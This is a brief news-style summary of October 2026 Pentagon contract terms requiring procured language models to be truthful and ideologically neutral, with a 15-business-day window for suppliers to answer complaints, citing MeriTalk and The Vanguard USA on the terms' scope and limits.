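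In October 2026 the Pentagon issued standard contract terms that require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. A supplier has 15 business days to respond to a complaint about a model's output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The truthfulness and neutrality requirements don't cover how a model should respond to an unlawful order, and the White House memo they are based on doesn't apply to national security systems, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* notes.
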